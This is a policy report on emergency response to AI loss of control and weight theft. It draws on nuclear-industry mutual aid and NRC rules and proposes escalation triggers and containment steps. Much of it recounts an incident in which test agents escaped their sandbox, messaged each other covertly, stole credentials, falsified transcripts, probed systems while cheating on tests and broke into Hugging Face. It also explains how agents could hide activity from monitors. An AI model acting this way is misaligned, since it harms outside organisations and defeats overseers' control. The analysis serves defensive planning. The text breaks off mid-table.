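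SAFER tested its arrangements in two demonstrations, one by road at Three Mile Island and one by air at the Surry plant in Virginia. In each, it called out its team and activated the control centre and a response centre, but only simulated the long journey. For Three Mile Island, organisers had placed a high-pressure pump at the off-site staging area beforehand, and a lorry carried it from there to the site. At Surry, they had placed the pump inside the site. Staff simulated the handover at both plants.

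In separate timed tests, crews took a set of equipment from a response centre to an airport, cleared it through security, loaded it onto an aircraft, unloaded it and took it back. Mundy and Brush report that the demonstrations met their objectives and showed that several improvements were needed. The exercises give reasonable evidence that people would respond when called and that the equipment fits the aircraft. They give much weaker evidence that it would arrive within 24 hours after a real disaster, because none included a long drive over damaged roads, a helicopter lift or simultaneous requests from several plants.

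### Who owns and pays for the shared equipment

Sharing makes rare equipment cheaper, but it also gives each company a reason to let the others pay. The nuclear industry dealt with this by having every company that relies on SAFER sign an agreement with the Pooled Equipment Inventory Company (PEICo), a membership corporation without owners that holds legal title to the equipment. The industry did not need to create a new organisation, because PEICo had already spent thirty years storing expensive spare parts for power companies, and half of them already belonged to that scheme.

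The companies surveyed their reactors in December 2012 and then looked for specifications that would suit most of them. If at least 70 per cent of the reactor units agree to buy an item, all the units share its cost equally, so a company may pay for a generator it did not ask for. For less common items, such as water-treatment units, the companies that want them form a committee and split the cost. For each purchase, the companies review or vote on the specification, the request for bids, the choice of supplier and the final order. Their representatives can also change the rules for storage and maintenance by majority vote.

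Standard connections are as important as the money, because a borrowed pump is useless if its hoses do not fit. The companies therefore agreed on common mechanical and electrical fittings and applied them to their own portable equipment too. SAFER sends technicians with each shipment to train the plant's staff, and the technicians stay until the plant releases them.

The contracts renew automatically, and a company that wants to leave must give a year's notice. If an item becomes unavailable, SAFER has 90 days to repair it, replace it, or provide an equivalent. Auditors from member companies examine PEICo every three years, and the NRC can inspect the scheme without warning. However, the orders with transport suppliers leave out the usual right of access for inspectors, because these suppliers provide a service rather than a product. SAFER relies on drills and annual reviews of the suppliers'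 transport plans to check that the suppliers are ready.

Mutual aid agreements like SAFER have to settle in advance who may ask for help, whether the helper may refuse, who directs borrowed staff, who pays, and who is liable if the help does damage. Otherwise the parties will argue about these questions during the emergency. In SAFER, for instance, the leader of the control centre decides which plant comes first when several need the same equipment. Oil companies and state governments have settled these questions differently.

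The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, requires owners of oil tankers and many terminals to plan for a worst-case spill. They must secure enough private staff and equipment in advance, by contract or another approved means. Most hire a specialist such as the Marine Spill Response Corporation, a non-profit that keeps vessels, floating barriers and oil skimmers for many clients. The Coast Guard classifies these specialists by capacity and sets planning times for their arrival. At a terminal in one of the busiest port areas, the first equipment should arrive within six hours, with more following within 30 and 54 hours. Federal law protects responders from most claims for damage caused by their clean-up work, though not from claims for injury or gross negligence. Crews also get regular practice on small spills, unlike a team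 that responds only to reactor meltdowns. However, BP's plan misjudged the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, and its response contracts could not make up for that.

Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and all fifty states have joined, states send each other people and equipment instead of drawing on a shared stockpile. After a governor declares an emergency, the state asks the others for help, and they reply with what they can send and what it will cost. The receiving state directs the visitors' work, recognises their professional licences, repays their home state and accepts liability for their actions as if they were its own staff. The home state pays compensation if they are hurt. States sent more than 65,000 people through the compact after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. But a state may keep whatever it needs to protect its own residents,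 so the compact works best for long emergencies in which most of the country is safe. An AI developer with only hours to stop an uncontrolled system could not depend on help that others could refuse.

### The 2019 rule and what it left out

The 2012 order applied to particular licences. To put its requirements into the general regulations, the NRC created 10 CFR 50.155, which took effect on 9 September 2019. An operator must have:

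- strategies for cooling the fuel and protecting the containment after the loss of alternating current and the normal means of removing heat, including a way to obtain help from outside;
- guidelines for losing a large area of the plant to fire or explosions;
- equipment with enough capacity, reasonably protected from natural hazards as severe as those assumed in the plant's design basis;
- training for the people who would carry out the strategies;
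- a reliable means of measuring the water level in the spent fuel pool;
- records showing that the plant still complies after any change to its arrangements.

The NRC estimated that the rule would cost about $110,000 a site, or $7.2 million in total. This covers only checking existing arrangements against the new text, because operators had already bought the equipment to comply with the order. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* quotes the head of the trade body NEI as saying that the equipment added for events beyond the design basis cost more than $4 billion. That is about $60 million for each of the roughly 65 sites implied by the NRC's estimate. The figure comes from an interested party, but it is a better guide than $110,000 to what a country starting with nothing would spend.

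The NRC's November 2015 proposal was stricter. It would have required operators to protect their equipment against the flood and earthquake hazards they had recalculated with modern methods since Fukushima. It would also have required drills, minimum arrangements for staffing and communications, a defined chain of command, and the ability to estimate releases from several reactors and fuel pools at once. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove all these requirements. NRC staff had also wanted to require severe accident guidelines, which plant staff use once a core is melting, but the commissioners removed that requirement in August 2015, before the NRC published the proposal. Operators keep such guidelines voluntarily.

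Drills remain in the guidance, normally once every eight years. Guidance is weaker than a rule because an operator may use another method if it can show that the method meets the regulation. One commenter had asked for a drill at least every three years, arguing that skills would decline steadily between tests, and another for one every year or two. The industry accepted the rule in general, but as late as July 2017 Pollock (2017) objected on NEI's behalf to how the draft described the drills, in *Industry Concern with the Wording of the Drill and Exercises Requirements*.

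The majority, Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, relied on the NRC's "backfit rule", which limits new requirements for licensed plants. The agency may impose one if the public would otherwise lack adequate protection. If not, it must show that the change would improve safety substantially and enough to justify its cost. The NRC concluded that the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection, and that turning guidance on drills into law would add little. It also argued that a fixed requirement could discourage operators from finding better ways to train. The agency could still order changes at any plant where the recalculated hazards showed a problem.

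NRC commissioner Jeff Baran (2019), who voted against the rule, told senators that the equipment "must work when called upon" and that the rule no longer ensured that it would. Plants could base their preparations on flood estimates made decades earlier, even though the commissioners had repeatedly and unanimously found it necessary to protect against the updated hazards. He saw the power to order changes at individual plants as a separate safeguard, never meant to replace the rule. He also wanted to require routine drills, adequate staffing and working communications. Stephen Burns, the other dissenter, pointed out that the Fukushima accident happened because the operator and its regulator had not acted on new knowledge about floods.

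The recalculated hazards were often much worse than the old ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that opposed the cuts, told Power Magazine that about two-thirds of American plants faced flood hazards beyond those they were designed for. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new estimate of flooding from intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the level in the original design.

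Baran's case is strongest on storage. FLEX exists for events more severe than a plant's design basis, yet the rule requires plants to protect the equipment only against hazards as severe as the design basis. A flood high enough to disable the permanent generators could also reach the portable ones, and the shared equipment might be a day away. The majority's argument about backfitting concerns whether the NRC could legally justify the added requirement, so the gap remains at any plant where the agency does not order a specific change.

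The arguments for and against requiring drills are more evenly balanced. Operators had already timed the essential steps, and the guidance still calls for practice. But many of the people who took part in those timings may have left their plants within eight years, and the NRC would find it harder to penalise an operator for skipping a drill that is only in guidance.

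## Deciding what counts as an AI emergency and who declares it

A reactor's shift manager knows in advance which instrument readings require declaring an emergency. By contrast, Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that AI developers' safety frameworks took no consistent approach to escalating loss-of-control incidents, and that there were no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Participants in crisis exercises counted pre-agreed thresholds among their priorities, according to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

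### What developers have published since

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, comes closest to a complete public trigger. It describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

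The requirement covers reinforcement learning and evaluations when models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all tool use. OpenAI has also described a monitor for long-running agents that can automatically pause a session and prompt the user to look more closely.

OpenAI has published less about its general procedure. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which staff use to decide whether an event is an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. The framework doesn't specify the severity levels, any time limits for responding or which role has the authority to halt a system. It sets three tiers for loss of control, but these are based on what a model is capable of, such as evading monitoring, rather than what it has done. The tiers can help a developer choose safeguards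 before release, but they can't help an engineer decide whether to shut a system down during an incident.

Anthropic's published arrangements name the decision-makers more clearly, but for decisions about capability test results rather than live incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive reviewed these results and decided whether to escalate. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. It also has a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers sabotage, loss of control, the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. Two senior people can take several days to weigh test results, but they may have only minutes to decide during a live incident.

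Other developers' frameworks have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA 75 per cent for its escalation procedures. The passages it quotes mention reducing access, rolling a model back to an earlier version and holding regular drills, but no threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records one developer's numerical limit for loss of control, a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on a benchmark called MASK. Staff can measure that rate only by running a test, so they can't use it to recognise that an incident has begun.

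### What makes a trigger usable

A trigger needs an observable event, a person who can see it, a time limit and a fixed consequence. This example has all four: "If an agent connects to an unapproved outside address, the security duty officer has 15 minutes to confirm that somebody authorised it. Otherwise the officer stops the run." An instruction such as "Escalate if a model appears to be escaping control" has none of them.

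It is easy to write a threshold that nobody can check quickly. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado cite a European Union test of whether an incident infringed obligations protecting fundamental rights. A lawyer might need weeks to decide that. Gomez and Machado suggest choosing measurable substitutes before an incident occurs.

The person responsible also needs access to the evidence. A duty officer can't act on unusual network traffic if only the cloud provider can see the traffic records. The plan must specify what happens when the time limit runs out, because otherwise an unanswered alarm stays open indefinitely. It must also specify what happens once an emergency is declared, or people will have to hold a second meeting to decide what to do.

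### How one set of triggers performed on real incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and applies them to ten documented cases. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within scope. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, even with no confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. For anything else, the assessor groups related incidents, grades the harm, and considers whether it crosses borders or is irreversible. Finally, the assessor checks for near misses.

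The case for escalating before harm occurs rests on three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Theft of model weights fits the third condition well, because a developer may see the copying but not what the thief does afterwards. Health authorities already escalate this early for smallpox, and must report even a single case to the World Health Organization.

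Under the study's criteria, five of the ten cases led to escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. The only loss-of-control case involved a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. It led to an alert, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model. None of the ten cases involved weight theft. The study gives good reasons for treating loss of control and weight theft as immediate triggers, but its cases provide little evidence of how well those triggers work. The study also acknowledges that other assessors might have judged the cases differently.

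Gomez and Machado's main finding is that the triggers for declaring an AI emergency depend on how emergencies are defined, and that those definitions depend on data. Loss of control is one of the areas where they find the definitions weakest. The data are also scattered across companies, so each company may miss a pattern that spans several of them. Developers usually see the first signs of danger, but Gomez and colleagues argue that developers have the least incentive to report those signs.

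Two of their design choices would also help inside a company. They group incidents that share a cause, so several minor events can add up to a serious one. They also leave out intent, because assessors can rarely establish it early. A duty officer who has to stop an agent doesn't need to know whether it is pursuing a goal of its own or following a badly written instruction.

### Whether a duty officer could use the degrees of loss of control

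The distinction between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control helps an organisation decide what to prepare for. Stix and colleagues derived it from 130 publications. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, 12 of which were concrete enough for the economic damage to be estimated. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapting a threshold that the US government had used for national-level events. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict, and the least damaging would cost about $30 billion.

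Suppose a duty officer learns that an agent, asked to fix a software fault, has found a password and started three rented servers. The damage so far is a $40 bill, so measured by cost the event is a deviation. If the agent is copying itself, this may be the start of a bounded loss of control, but the officer can't put a figure on damage that hasn't happened. The officer also can't judge how hard the event will be to contain until somebody tries. The playbook uses the same economic estimate for severity and for difficulty of interruption, so it has no separate measure of that difficulty.

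Stix and colleagues, writing for policymakers, caution that the boundaries between degrees are not exact, that it may be difficult to say when control was lost, and that an event can move from one degree to another. The degrees are therefore a poor basis for declaring an emergency. But a duty officer can observe one part of the idea, whether the system stops when staff tell it to.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels from 0 to 5, based on signs such as deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. These levels are better suited to a periodic briefing on the state of the field than to a single incident, because one event could easily fit two of them. An isolated event in a deployed system belongs at level 2, but it could also show evidence of strategic concealment, which belongs at level 4. Gruetzemacher's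 three classes of severity, which are matched to containment measures, are closer to an operational scale.

### A worked four-level scale

The scale below is this report's own illustration for a hypothetical developer. No company uses it, and a real developer would have to base the figures on its own normal traffic and staffing. Either trigger is enough to reach a level, and an incident can start at any level.

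| Level | Loss-of-control trigger | Weight-theft trigger | Who declares, and by when | What follows automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | A control blocks an agent's attempt to use a login or address outside its task | An account opens weight files without a matching approved job | Engineer on call, within 30 minutes | Software suspends the session or account and saves the logs elsewhere |
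| 2. Alert | An agent gets past a control but stays on company machines | Somebody copies weights to a company machine not approved to hold them | Security duty officer, within 15 minutes | Software pauses the run, blocks the affected machines' outside connections and pages the safety and security leads |
| 3. Emergency | An agent reaches an outside computer without permission | Data sent from the weight servers to an unapproved address exceeds 2 per cent of the weights' size | Security duty officer, within 15 minutes | Software isolates the run and the weight servers; on declaration, the model loses all tool access and the full response team reports |
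| 4. Extreme emergency | Staff still see activity from the system 30 minutes after ordering every copy to stop | Data sent to an unapproved address exceeds half the weights' size | Security duty officer or incident commander, within 10 minutes | All level 3 steps apply; staff also stop other frontier training and call the cloud providers and the government contact |

Each deadline runs from the time of the alert. If the responsible person has not declared the level or shown that the alarm is false by then, the declaration takes effect automatically. Three level 1 events with the same cause within 30 days count as level 2. The level 4 theft trigger is set at half the size of the weights because a thief can compress the files.

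Software has to act before anyone declares a level 3 theft. At ten billion bits a second, 2 per cent of a one-terabyte file can be copied out in 16 seconds and the whole file in about 13 minutes, before the duty officer's deadline. The declaration still matters because it brings in people and gives them powers that software doesn't have.

Suppose an agent logs in to a rented server at 02:00, and the developer has no record of allowing it. Software isolates the run at once. The duty officer can't reach the researcher in charge, and declares level 3 at 02:13. At 03:20 the researcher calls back and explains that a colleague had approved the login in a private message. The developer lost about an hour of work, and learned that staff are giving agents permissions that its monitoring can't detect.

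### False alarms and missed alarms

How often a company should accept such losses depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a full pause costs $2 million and prevents $1 billion of damage if the alarm is real. Pausing is worthwhile if

chance that the alarm is real > cost of pausing ÷ damage prevented

which here is 1 in 500. Suppose also that the monitoring system raises 100 alarms a year and exactly one in 500 is real, or one every five years on average. Staff who check an alarm correctly clear 95 per cent of the false ones, but wrongly clear 5 per cent of the real ones. All these figures are invented.

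| Policy | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | $200 million |
| Pause fully at every alarm | $200 million |
| Check for 30 minutes, then pause if in doubt | $20 million, or $115 million if half of real incidents become irreversible during the check |
| Cut the affected run off from the network for $50,000, then check and pause if in doubt | $25 million, if the cut holds |

A low-risk, reversible first step gives people time to investigate, which far outweighs the disruption it causes. This is the best argument for letting software take small actions automatically and leaving more disruptive ones to people. It applies only when the first step is low-risk. Disconnecting an experimental run does little harm, but disconnecting a service that hospitals use could injure patients.

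The calculation also assumes that staff stay alert, although they would see 499 false alarms for each real one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed emergencies let harm accumulate. If tired staff wrongly cleared half of the real alarms instead of 5 per cent, the last policy would cost about $115 million a year.

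Better monitoring can reduce both kinds of error, but it requires more computing. OpenAI says its new system uses computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company has not said what share of its total computing that is, so outsiders can't work out the overall computing requirement.

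### Acting on suspicion

OpenAI's rule for critical alerts puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so doubt leads to a pause. This makes sense because staff can restart a training run. But the rule's two 30-minute periods add up to an hour, which would be too slow for the 13-minute transfer.

Legal definitions often require much more evidence. California's Senate Bill 53 counts weight theft and loss of control as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a legislative definition that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights but would still require death or injury for loss of control. A developer that copied either definition into its internal plan would declare a loss-of-control emergency only after someone had been hurt or killed.

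The more harm a response could do, the more evidence it should require. A suspicious login is enough to suspend one session. Before switching off a public service, the duty officer should have a second piece of evidence, unless waiting for it would allow something irreversible to happen. Mengesha describes a case that developers' current policies do not clearly cover, in which a model copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself further. On the worked scale, this is at least level 3, whatever the copy does next.

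### When the evidence comes from the system under suspicion

OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text does not always reflect a model's real motivations or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

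The trigger can fail without anyone making a mistake, because an agent or intruder can make an incident look like normal operation. Suppose an agent copies files to an outside server and records the transfer as a routine backup. The monitoring software finds nothing wrong in the record, so it sends no alert and the duty officer's 15 minutes never start. An intruder who controls a weight server can also prevent an alert by deleting the server's access log.

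OpenAI's governance framework covers models that can defeat this kind of monitoring. Its second tier for loss of control includes the ability to reliably evade chain-of-thought monitoring. In the third tier, monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion or rule it out. Staff could never conclusively clear an alarm about a third-tier model from the model's reasoning alone, so the rule would require a pause at every critical alert unless they had other evidence.

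Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity help because they don't depend on what the model writes, but they still take all their data from the model. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and a monitor built on a model similar to the suspect one may have the same blind spots. A developer therefore needs some records that the suspect system can't change. Separate network equipment can measure the data leaving a server, a cloud provider can report new machines and logins, and security staff can plant decoy passwords that no legitimate job would use.

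Two more rules would strengthen the worked scale. If the monitoring feed from a running agent stops for ten minutes, the duty officer should treat it as a level 2 event. If the agent's own record conflicts with an independent one, the officer should classify the incident by the record that indicates the more severe event. Independent records have limits. A network meter, for example, shows how much encrypted data left the network but not what the data contained. Independent records also don't help once a developer has released a model's weights openly.

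### Who may declare an emergency

The person who declares an emergency should not be responsible for the product that would be paused. In the calculation above, society should accept a pause if the chance that the alarm is real is at least 1 in 500. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the $1 billion in damage, it would break even at 1 in 50. A product manager with a launch date to meet may want even more certainty before pausing. A security duty officer who does not report to that manager has less reason to wait.

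Anyone on the research team should be able to raise the emergency level, but only someone outside the team should be able to lower it. Outsiders know less about the system, so a security officer may stop a week's work over a strange connection that a research engineer might have recognised at once as a harmless test. The engineer should therefore be on the call, but should not have a veto.

OpenAI's August rule involves safety and security staff as well as the research team, so the researchers don't decide alone whether to pause their own work. But it makes the teams jointly responsible for the pause and doesn't say who decides if they disagree. The governance framework gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight of risk for European purposes, but a board can't settle such a disagreement in half an hour, as one named duty officer could.

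The chief executive will probably keep the power to overrule that officer, since the chief executive answers for the whole company. The plan can make this power harder to misuse by requiring the chief executive to give reasons in writing and notify a board committee immediately. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments set up disclosure channels and whistleblower safeguards for developers' employees, which would give an overruled officer another place to report the concern. The officer also needs protection after a false alarm, because if the first person to stop a valuable run in good faith loses a promotion over it, the next one will wait for proof.

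## Stopping an AI system that is operating outside control

Once somebody has declared an emergency, responders have to confirm what the AI system is doing, contain it, preserve the evidence, remove the cause and restore services in stages. Each step needs equipment, permissions or contacts that staff cannot arrange in an hour.

| Step | What responders do | What must be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
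| Confirm | Find out which system is acting and which machines and accounts it can reach | A register of every running job and every copy of the model; logs the system cannot alter; phones and a messaging service outside the company's network |
| Contain | Cut outside connections, cancel credentials, stop the system's processes and, if that fails, cut the power | A tested command that stops every run of a given model; credentials that staff can revoke together; written authority to cut network and power; a named contact at each cloud provider |
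| Preserve evidence | Copy logs, disks and memory before anyone rebuilds a machine | Storage the system cannot reach; analysis tools that work on real attack material |
| Remove the cause | Repair the weakness, delete what the system left behind, rebuild machines, and withdraw or retrain the model | Clean copies of software, kept offline; reserved computing capacity that shares no network or passwords with the suspect machines |
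| Restore | Bring services back one group at a time | An order of priority, a condition for each stage and a named person to approve it |

In the well-documented attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, responders had to attempt all five steps. The attack did not meet the definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ways to pass the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

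Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed the agents' side of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the response times below are OpenAI's own. The time of the last attack comes from Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

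| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents that are misusing an internal service. They let the run continue |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service. They take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face's production systems |
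| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action against Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity inside its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
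| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down every job using the research model's family, and lock its weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI did nothing deliberate to end the attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face's security team cut off network access the next day. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, a week after the attack had ended (OpenAI, 2026).

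### Confirming what is happening

The responders on 27 June worked out that agents in a test run were using the service to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. But when a second team investigated the same service a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why those messages mattered. A shared incident record would have shown them the June finding.

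On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. The alert was about unusual activity by internal accounts, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys (at 14:43), took full control of an underlying machine (at 15:59) and created an administrator account (at 16:48). Under OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for critical alerts, responders would have paused the runs by 12:33, but only if they had known which runs to pause or been willing to pause them all. A register matching every internal account to a job and its owner would have let them identify the runs.

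Responders also need a way to communicate that the AI system cannot monitor. During the attack, agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, and the secrets they read at OpenAI on 19 July included some belonging to its security monitoring tool. If a response team had discussed its plans on the usual chat service, the agents might have learned which accounts it was about to close. An inexpensive remedy is to keep a few phones and laptops that have never joined the company network, a conference line from another supplier, and a printed list of phone numbers.

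### Containing it

Responders should usually cut outside connections first, because this protects other organisations within seconds and leaves the machines running for investigators to copy. They then cancel credentials and stop the system's processes. Cutting the power is the surest step, but it erases the data in the machines' memory and stops unrelated work on them. The duty officer needs written authority to order either the disconnection or the power cut, and someone at the data centre must know the officer has it.

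Responders have to cancel all credentials at the same time, because an AI system that keeps one may use it to get others. By 19 July, agents at OpenAI could issue themselves new administrator credentials, so closing a single account would not have kept them out. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. A mass cancellation also locks out staff and breaks any service that relies on the old passwords, so responders need emergency accounts that will still work afterward and a list of what will stop working.

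The system may have taken over the developer's own controls. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's machines in a public cloud and set up connections that might have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A cloud provider can cut off such machines without using the customer's compromised accounts. The provider must first confirm that the request is genuine, because an agent with access to company messages could pose as an employee. The developer and the provider can agree beforehand on a phone number the provider will call to confirm the request, and on a short list of people who may give the order.

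OpenAI had no quick way to stop a whole class of tests. It is now building tools to find and halt runs across the company by model, agent type or task. It is also building a system that ends a test if nobody responds to a pager alert.

### Pausing training

Pausing training contains an incident in two ways. First, it stops agents from doing damage with the real tools they use during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In May, two months before the attack, agents in OpenAI's training runs had already reached the internet without permission. Second, it prevents further training that may strengthen the behaviour responders are trying to remove. OpenAI's later review found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that in one of them the model increasingly probed the systems around it.

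OpenAI stopped all training of the research model five days after linking its agents to the attack. It extended the stop to derived models, which may have inherited the behaviour. On 23 July, staff reported that every job in that model family had been shut down, but on 29 July they found another version, which shows why a developer needs a register of copies.

A pause is one of the cheaper strong measures, since a developer can resume a run from a saved version of the model. In a hypothetical example, 50,000 idle processors at $2 an hour each would cost $2.4 million a day. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks, which at that rate would cost about $34 million. Falling behind competitors may hurt the company more, and it gives managers a reason to keep a pause narrow or end it early. A pause has no effect on accounts and files that agents have left elsewhere,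 or on copies of the weights outside the company.

### Preserving the evidence

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because it had kept evidence. Agents had used someone's account at an outside storage service, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of the credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the files to stop further harm, they might have treated the incident as internal for much longer.

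Evidence from the suspect system may be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers assessed. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, and responders would need an independent record to check whether the system's evidence is accurate.

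There is also too much evidence for people to read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Staff first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

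Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a suitable model vetted and ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. A developer can test whether its chosen model will work in an afternoon by giving it the records of an old intrusion. The developer should still expect mistakes, because Wijk and colleagues, who relied heavily on AI agents to read over a thousand very long transcripts, described those agents as often unreliable.

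### Removing the cause

Resuming work too soon can lead to another incident, as it did at OpenAI between 5 and 8 July. Responders removed a shared password, blocked the weak points they had found and rebuilt the service, which closed the route that agents had used in June. They did not change the tests or the research model that had taken part in the June intrusion. Agents found another route to the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

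On 19 July, agents running on another research model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to search for anything a later agent could use, as well as anything still running.

An AI incident can also have causes that security teams would not normally look for. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, which suggests that unsolvable tasks drove much of the behaviour. Removing them would be easy, but changing what a model has learned is harder. OpenAI reports that models' tendency to attack surrounding systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its public products. This result comes from the company's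 own early experiments. The models' weights also stay the same, so the tendency could return in another setting.

According to The Decoder, METR says an investigation of this kind should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer has to be able to keep the model contained for that long, so its contracts with customers need to allow for the interruption.

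Responders need to rebuild from software they know is clean, and backups from the previous month may not be. The first file that agents are known to have written to OpenAI's service dates from 20 April, three months before the company began its full rebuild. A developer therefore needs some copies that are many months old and have stayed offline, and a way to check that nobody has altered them.

The developer also needs reserved computing capacity on which to restore essential services while investigators leave the suspect machines untouched. Without it, staff will be under pressure to return those machines to service before investigators finish searching for anything the AI system left behind. Keeping processors idle is expensive, but lending them to ordinary projects would defeat the purpose of reserving them. A contract for capacity at a second cloud provider, available within a few hours,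 is a cheaper compromise, as long as the developer uses different passwords for the two providers.

### Restoring in stages

After the July attack, OpenAI decided separately whether each kind of work could resume, with restrictions covering the network, the instructions given to models, and monitoring. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests. Its new procedure will also define who may approve a return to service. The team whose project is waiting should not make that decision.

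For a model that has attacked outside systems, the stages might be as follows.

1. Staff run the model on clean machines with no tools and no network, and repeat the tasks that led to the incident.
2. They add tools inside an isolated machine, along with decoy passwords.
3. They allow connections to a few approved addresses, with a person watching.
4. They return the model to normal work, and keep the extra monitoring for some months.

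If the behaviour recurs, responders return the model to the first stage. A period without it isn't enough to show that the response worked, because a system trying to avoid removal has a reason to stay quiet. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing computers back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until responders have fully verified that the threat is gone. Services that people's lives depend on may have to resume sooner, on reserved machines and with a different model.

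### Which delays a standing plan would have shortened

The estimates in the last two columns assume that OpenAI had the equipment described above and that it worked.

| Delay | What happened | With a standing plan | Would it have protected Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
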